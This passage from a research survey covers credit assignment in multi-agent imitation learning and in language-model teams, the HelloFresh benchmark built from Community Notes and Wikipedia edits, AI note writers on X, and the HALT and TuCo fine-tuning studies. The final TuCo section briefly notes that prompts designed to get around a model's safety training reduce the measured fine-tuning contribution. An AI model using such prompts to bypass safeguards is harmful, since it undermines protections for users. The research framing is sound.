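In 3s_vs_5z, a StarCraft battle between three ranged units and five close-combat units, the method scored 20.31, compared with 16.63 for filtering by group and 13.10 for copying everyone. However, the researchers had filtered the data for high-scoring groups before selecting individuals, so the 20.31 doesn't show how well the Exchange Value would do alone.

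The test on human data used the cooking game Overcooked. In the Cramped Room layout, the method scored 170.89, compared with 163.34 for filtering by group and 153.34 for copying everyone. These gains are modest, since a delivered soup is worth 20 points in the standard game and the advantage over the group filter is less than half a soup per game. This is still the more relevant result for the original problem because the demonstrators were people.

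The one exception was data with adversarial agents in another Overcooked layout, Coordination Ring, where filtering by group did better, with 14.6 against 12.4. This is possibly because an adversary ruins nearly every game it joins, so the high-scoring groups already contain few adversaries. The Exchange Value also keeps the good cooks' records from the ruined games, where much of their behaviour may have been a response to sabotage and so a poor model for normal play.

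### Where the assumptions matter

The method depends entirely on the score. Since Exchange Values sum to zero, somebody always scores at or above zero, even in a dataset where everybody drives dangerously. A designer who wants driving that is safe, rather than just safer than the dataset's average, needs another standard. When no score exists, Bui and Mai (2025), in *MisoDICE*, use language models and preference-based learning to pick out expert-quality recordings of cooperative teams. But they label whole trajectories, which doesn't identify weak members of good teams.

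The method also requires agents to behave consistently from one episode to the next. A driver who is careful by day and reckless at night receives a single value, so the method copies or discards both kinds of driving together. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) scores individual actions instead. Its algorithm alternates between training the scoring model and estimating each demonstrator's expertise as the share of their actions that score above 0.5. It then uses corrections on a small number of samples to ensure that high scores indicate good behaviour. This could retain the daytime driving, but the algorithm starts from each demonstrator's own actions and doesn't divide a group score among agents.

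The most restrictive assumption, made in the theory behind the score-based clustering, is that people's contributions are additive, as in the example with the good and bad drivers. Suppose instead that two of four drivers keep left and two keep right, and that a matching pair scores 10 and a mixed pair 0. Each driver belongs to one matching pair and two mixed ones, so the groups with that driver average $\tfrac{10}{3}$. The three groups without the driver also contain one matching pair, so they average $\tfrac{10}{3}$ too. Everyone's Exchange Value is therefore zero, and a search for the clusters with the largest spread in value would not favor separating left from right. Filtering by group would keep both matching pairs, and a single policy trained on them could still learn to drive on either side. Neither method can choose a convention, because the score depends on whether people match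 rather than on anyone's individual quality.

Copying has weaknesses even when the right people are selected. Freihaut et al. (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, show that behaviour cloning can leave substantial regret in some multi-agent games, meaning an agent could gain a lot by departing from the copied strategy. One reason, according to *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, is that an agent trained to match experts in the situations they demonstrated learns little about what to do when another agent deliberately steers the game elsewhere. A policy cloned from considerate drivers may therefore do badly once other drivers learn to exploit it.

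Franzmeyer and colleagues warn against using Exchange Values to judge people. In the left-and-right example, all four people would receive the same score whether or not they were good drivers. A person's score also depends on the comparison group and the chosen measure of success. Some errors are tolerable if they only remove a few hours of driving from a training set, but much less so if an employer or insurer acts on the score.

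### Credit in teams of language models

Developers who combine several language models into a team have a similar problem, but they can rerun the team after changing a member. Many of their methods do this by removing a member. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a worker's credit is the accuracy of the team's result minus the accuracy after masking out that worker. The planner, which directs the others, earns a fraction of the workers' average positive credit. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) instead proposes Shapley values, which are negative for agents that make the result worse and close to zero for those that only duplicate another's work.

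Removing an agent brings back the football problem, because some teams can't function with a position empty. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared removal with replacement, in which an agent keeps its role but runs on a different language model. They measured how evenly each method spread the credit, from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (equal shares). For teams with a central coordinator on PlanCraft, a planning test based on Minecraft, removal scored 0.58 and replacement 0.93. Removal mainly identifies the coordinator, because the work stops without it.

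Replacement is closer to the Exchange Value because every position stays filled. But Lu and colleagues substituted one particular model, whereas the Exchange Value averages over the other agents in the dataset. Their results also depended on which model they substituted, and a larger model was not always better.

When they audited a medical team, replacing the models behind three agents raised the team's ethics score by 4 percentage points with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The ranking of agents by their effect on accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking by effect on ethics, so a developer who kept only the agents that helped with diagnosis could end up with a less ethical team.

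Rerunning a team takes a lot of compute, and estimates that use less vary in quality. Lu and colleagues used a language model to predict how a team would do without one of its members. On PlanCraft, its predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the real team failed. Removing one agent at a time was more reliable, and often gave a similar ranking to the Shapley value with between a twelfth and a half as many tokens. This method did much worse on a test of office tasks where two agents had the same role, because the team could spare either one, so both seemed to contribute almost nothing.

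Other researchers assign credit to single messages. C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State* (2026), generates several alternative messages for one agent at the same point in a conversation and continues each version until the team receives its final reward. This method also relies on substitution, but it swaps messages that the same agent might have sent, so the agent need not be equally useful throughout the conversation. The computation required grows with the length of the conversation and the number of messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) aims to reduce this computation by reusing training samples for its comparisons where possible.

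An agent may also contribute to a group's result without doing the task itself. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), models propose strategies, vote on one another's proposals and share a memory, and the system chooses one model to do the task. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, was seldom chosen for coding tasks but had a relatively high Shapley value on them, because its votes and additions to the memory helped the other models.

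## Testing and training language models for reliability (2024–2026)

In *HelloFresh*, Franzmeyer, Shtedritski and colleagues (2024) tested language models using the judgements of unpaid volunteers who check one another's work on X and Wikipedia every day.

Developers train language models on text from across the web, which may include published tests and their answers. A high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. Removing exact copies from the training data doesn't fully solve this, because the same questions also circulate in translation and paraphrase. Developers also tend to tune their models to well-known tests over time, and a fixed test can't cover events after it was written. HelloFresh avoids these problems with a steady supply of new items. For the first round, the researchers used only notes and edits written after the training cutoffs of all the tested models.

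### Notes and edits as test items

Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Contributors write short notes and rate each other's, and an algorithm classes a note as helpful only if enough people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. A model taking the test sees a post and a note, and must judge whether the post is misleading and whether the note is helpful. The test excludes posts with pictures or video, although more than half of all proposed notes concern such posts.

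Wikipedia has no comparable vote. An edit goes live at once, and anyone can undo it. Counting only undone edits as bad would miss those that somebody later corrects by rewriting the paragraph. HelloFresh therefore counts an edit as accepted if its paragraph stays the same through the next $N$ edits to the rest of the article, where

$$N = 2 + \frac{\text{number of paragraphs}}{10}.$$

In an article of 40 paragraphs, the edit has to survive six other edits. A reverted edit counts as rejected if the paragraph then stays unchanged for equally long. The researchers discarded all other edits, along with very short ones. The rule can fail in neglected articles, where a false sentence may survive only because nobody who knows the subject has read it.

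In the first of two test modes, the model answers yes or no directly. In the second, it writes a search query of at most 15 words. A program then fetches five web pages, none from X or Wikipedia, and the model summarises each one before answering.

### Five models in early 2024

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on about 3,000 notes and 4,000 edits. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

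The models' ranking was largely stable as the test's questions changed, which matters because such a test is useful only if its results remain comparable. GPT-4 came first on notes in each of four months, and GPT-3.5 came first on edits in each of four weeks. The ranking used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted items that are right) and recall (the share of right items that the model accepts). Without web search, GPT-4 had an F1 below 0.2 on edits. Unless most of the edits it accepted were bad, it accepted fewer than one good edit in eight, so its low score probably comes more from rejecting too many edits than from a lack of knowledge.

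Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed the scores considerably. To imitate a real deployment, the researchers chose the wording with the highest precision in the first half of the period and tested it on the second half. They considered only systems with a recall of at least 20%. The best precision was 75% on notes and 90% on edits, both without web search.

The 75% figure depends on the test set, in which half the notes were helpful. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, adjusts it to a more realistic mix. On a balanced set, 75% precision means that the model is three times as likely to accept a helpful note as an unhelpful one. Of the notes that received a verdict in January 2024, 7,688 were helpful and 3,600 were not. At that mix, precision would be

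$$\frac{3\times 7688}{3\times 7688+3600}\approx 0.86.$$

Despite this apparent improvement, the model's advantage over a program that accepts every note shrinks from 25 percentage points to 18, because that program would be right 68% of the time, compared with 50% on the test set. The calculation also leaves out the large majority of notes, which have no verdict.

Wikipedia's mix is far less balanced. Editors reverted only about 4% of the edits made that month, so the useful skill is finding the few bad ones. A model that accepted good edits with 90% precision and 20% recall on the balanced set would reject nearly all the bad edits on Wikipedia, but about 95% of the edits it rejected would be good.

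Web search mostly helped on notes. On edits it helped some models, including GPT-4, but lowered GPT-3.5's F1 by 7.3% and Mixtral's by 8.9%. The researchers suspected that the extra text confused these models, so they replaced the summaries of web pages with short texts on unrelated topics. GPT-3.5's score on edits then fell by 22.2% and Mixtral's by 4.3%. Since Mixtral did worse with relevant summaries than with irrelevant text, the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is the prompt for summarising web pages. The one in the paper's appendix for the Wikipedia test calls for a verdict on a social media post. This may be a misprint, but if the researchers used that prompt, the summaries were probably poor.

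All five models agreed less with the volunteers on notes with few votes. In the quarter of notes with 5 to 36 votes, F1 was about 30% lower than in the rest. The researchers suggest that X's algorithm is less reliable when there are few votes. Such notes may also concern more obscure posts, about which the models had less information, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The researchers acknowledge that the labels record consensus, not truth. An accurate note can fail because people on one side of an argument won't rate it helpful. A model with a perfect score would be excellent at predicting what the volunteers accept, which is valuable to the two sites, but it could still be wrong about the facts.

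The researchers planned to release new items every quarter, publish the labels a quarter later and keep a public leaderboard. It is unclear how long they did so. Franzmeyer's homepage lists the paper but mentions no later rounds.

### AI writers on X

HelloFresh tested whether language models could judge notes, and left whether they could write them to future work. X began to admit AI writers in September 2025, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors run the system. X's developer pages describe the interface as a pilot. Outside developers can enrol a program that searches for eligible posts, has its drafts evaluated and submits notes.

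A new AI writer must first pass three checks on its latest 50 drafts. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse filter, and enough of them must score well on a model that predicts helpfulness. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that contributors find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A 10% hit rate allows 50 notes a day, and a 20% hit rate allows 500. Human writers, who have no such quota, average about 1.4% on a similar measure. Only human ratings decide which notes appear on posts.

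Most of the AI notes come from X's own program, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, also reports that X runs the six dominant AI writers. In February 2026, X announced a trial in which AI drafts a note on request and revises it as contributors rate it and suggest changes (Roboin, *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes*, 2026).

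Before it submits a note, the Community Writer performs a task very close to the HelloFresh task. One of its filters is a version of the Grok language model that X's staff trained on Community Notes data to predict whether a note will be rated helpful. Another model monitors the ratings as they arrive and withdraws notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

This would change a HelloFresh test built from today's notes. The human ratings would still be fresh, but many weak AI drafts would never reach the raters. The remaining unhelpful AI notes would be ones that a model trained to recognise them had missed, so they would probably be harder for other models to recognise too. Training on past ratings also makes the gap between consensus and truth more important, because the writer learns what raters approve of, which depends only partly on accuracy.

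### Training a model to stop when unsure

HelloFresh tests how well a model judges other people's statements. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a method, which came out of Franzmeyer's internship at Meta, for making a model more selective about the statements it makes.

Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, training it further on a smaller set of good answers. Some of these answers contain facts or reasoning that the model never learned. Earlier studies found that training on such answers increases hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. A plausible reason is that the model learns to include a birth date in any biography, even one it never learned.

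HALT trains the model only on content it can already produce correctly. The pretrained model first answers each training question, with four solved examples to show the format. Software then splits the answer into fragments, such as single facts, reasoning steps or lines of code. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks the fragments for errors against a reference answer or, for biographies, the person's Wikipedia article.

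The next step depends on the type of answer. The facts in a biography don't depend on each other, so HALT deletes the false ones and keeps the rest. In a mathematical solution, later steps rely on earlier ones, so HALT replaces everything from the first error onward with "Unsure from here". If a five-step solution goes wrong at the third step, the model trains on the first two steps followed by that phrase.

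Like selection by Exchange Value, this method keeps the good part of a mixed dataset, but the data are the model's own answers. The model never receives a confidence score during training. The method assumes that a pretrained model already has an internal signal of how likely it is to be right, and that training on shortened answers teaches it to stop when that signal is weak.

HALT also lets a developer choose how cautious the model should be. The pretrained model answers each question several times, and HALT ranks the answers by accuracy. Training data made from less accurate answers contain less content, so they produce a more cautious model. But training on the least accurate answers could produce a model that gives almost no correct content.

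For the main test, the researchers trained one Llama 3 70B model on a mix of biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and introductory programming problems. They measured correctness, the share of the model's fragments that were right, and completeness, the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs. These correspond to precision and recall. With a cautious setting, correctness was 87%, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. Completeness was 53% of the level reached with standard fine-tuning, according to the abstract (the introduction gives 51%).

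### The price of caution

The cautious HALT model's absolute completeness was only 25%, which implies about 47% for standard fine-tuning. From these averages, for every 100 fragments that full answers would need, the standard model gives roughly 47 right and 45 wrong, while the HALT model gives roughly 25 right and 4 wrong. The HALT model withholds about one right fragment for every two wrong ones it avoids. This trade-off suits drug doses, where one error can do great harm, but not a first draft that somebody will check anyway.

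Shorter answers may be more accurate only because they stop before the difficult part. To test for this, the researchers included a baseline that randomly trims the ends of answers to about the length of HALT's. The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3 70B models trained on one domain at a time.

| Training method | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
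| Random trimming | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

HALT was clearly better on biographies. In the other domains, it mostly gave up completeness for correctness without improving the combination of the two. On medical questions it did no better than random trimming, so it isn't clear whether the model learned where to stop or just to stop sooner. HALT's results look stronger when completeness counts only the fragments that the pretrained model could get right. In coding, for example, HALT then scores 0.83 and standard fine-tuning scores 0.71. But this measure favours HALT, because HALT trains the model to produce those fragments.

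The results also depend on the evaluator. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand on 300 answers in each domain and found that it misjudged about 3% of the facts in biographies and nearly 15% of the lines of code. The error rate for code is higher than the cautious model's own average of 13% of fragments wrong. The paper describes no other scorer for the finished models, so if the evaluator tends to miss a certain kind of error, that error stays in the training data and also counts as correct in the results. The evaluator also needs reference answers, so a developer can't directly apply the method to questions that nobody has answered.

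To test whether HALT reduced the model's general usefulness, the researchers had another language model compare its answers with the base model's on 578 prompts. Excluding ties, the judge rated HALT's answers better in 66% of cases for biographies and in 42% to 45% for the other domains. All the prompts came from the same four domains, so the comparison is weak evidence about other abilities.

One variant of HALT avoids much of the loss of completeness by keeping the doubtful fragments and marking them as uncertain. If readers ignore the marks, the answers are about as complete as after standard fine-tuning. If they skip the marked parts, correctness improves about as much as with ordinary HALT. The researchers tested the variant on mathematics, medicine and coding, but left out biographies, where a model could list uncertain claims indefinitely.

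### How much fine-tuning shapes a response

HALT relies on the idea that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model uses what it has already learned. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. A language model processes text in layers, each of which adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a running internal state. The method runs the fine-tuned model and, at every layer, also computes what the same layer of the original model would have added. The difference is fine-tuning's contribution at that layer. If, at the last token of the prompt, $P$ is the sum of the original layers' additions and $F$ is the sum of the differences, the measure is $\|F\|/(\|P\|+\|F\|)$, where the bars denote the size of a vector. It is usually higher for chat prompts than for ordinary web text, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training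 generally lower it. Scaling the fine-tuning contribution up or down also changes a model's behaviour. In Llama 2 13B, for example, a 25% increase raised agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the model twice and requires both the original and the fine-tuned model, so outsiders can use it only when developers release both. It measures only the size of fine-tuning's contribution, so a high value doesn't mean that fine-tuning made the response more accurate.
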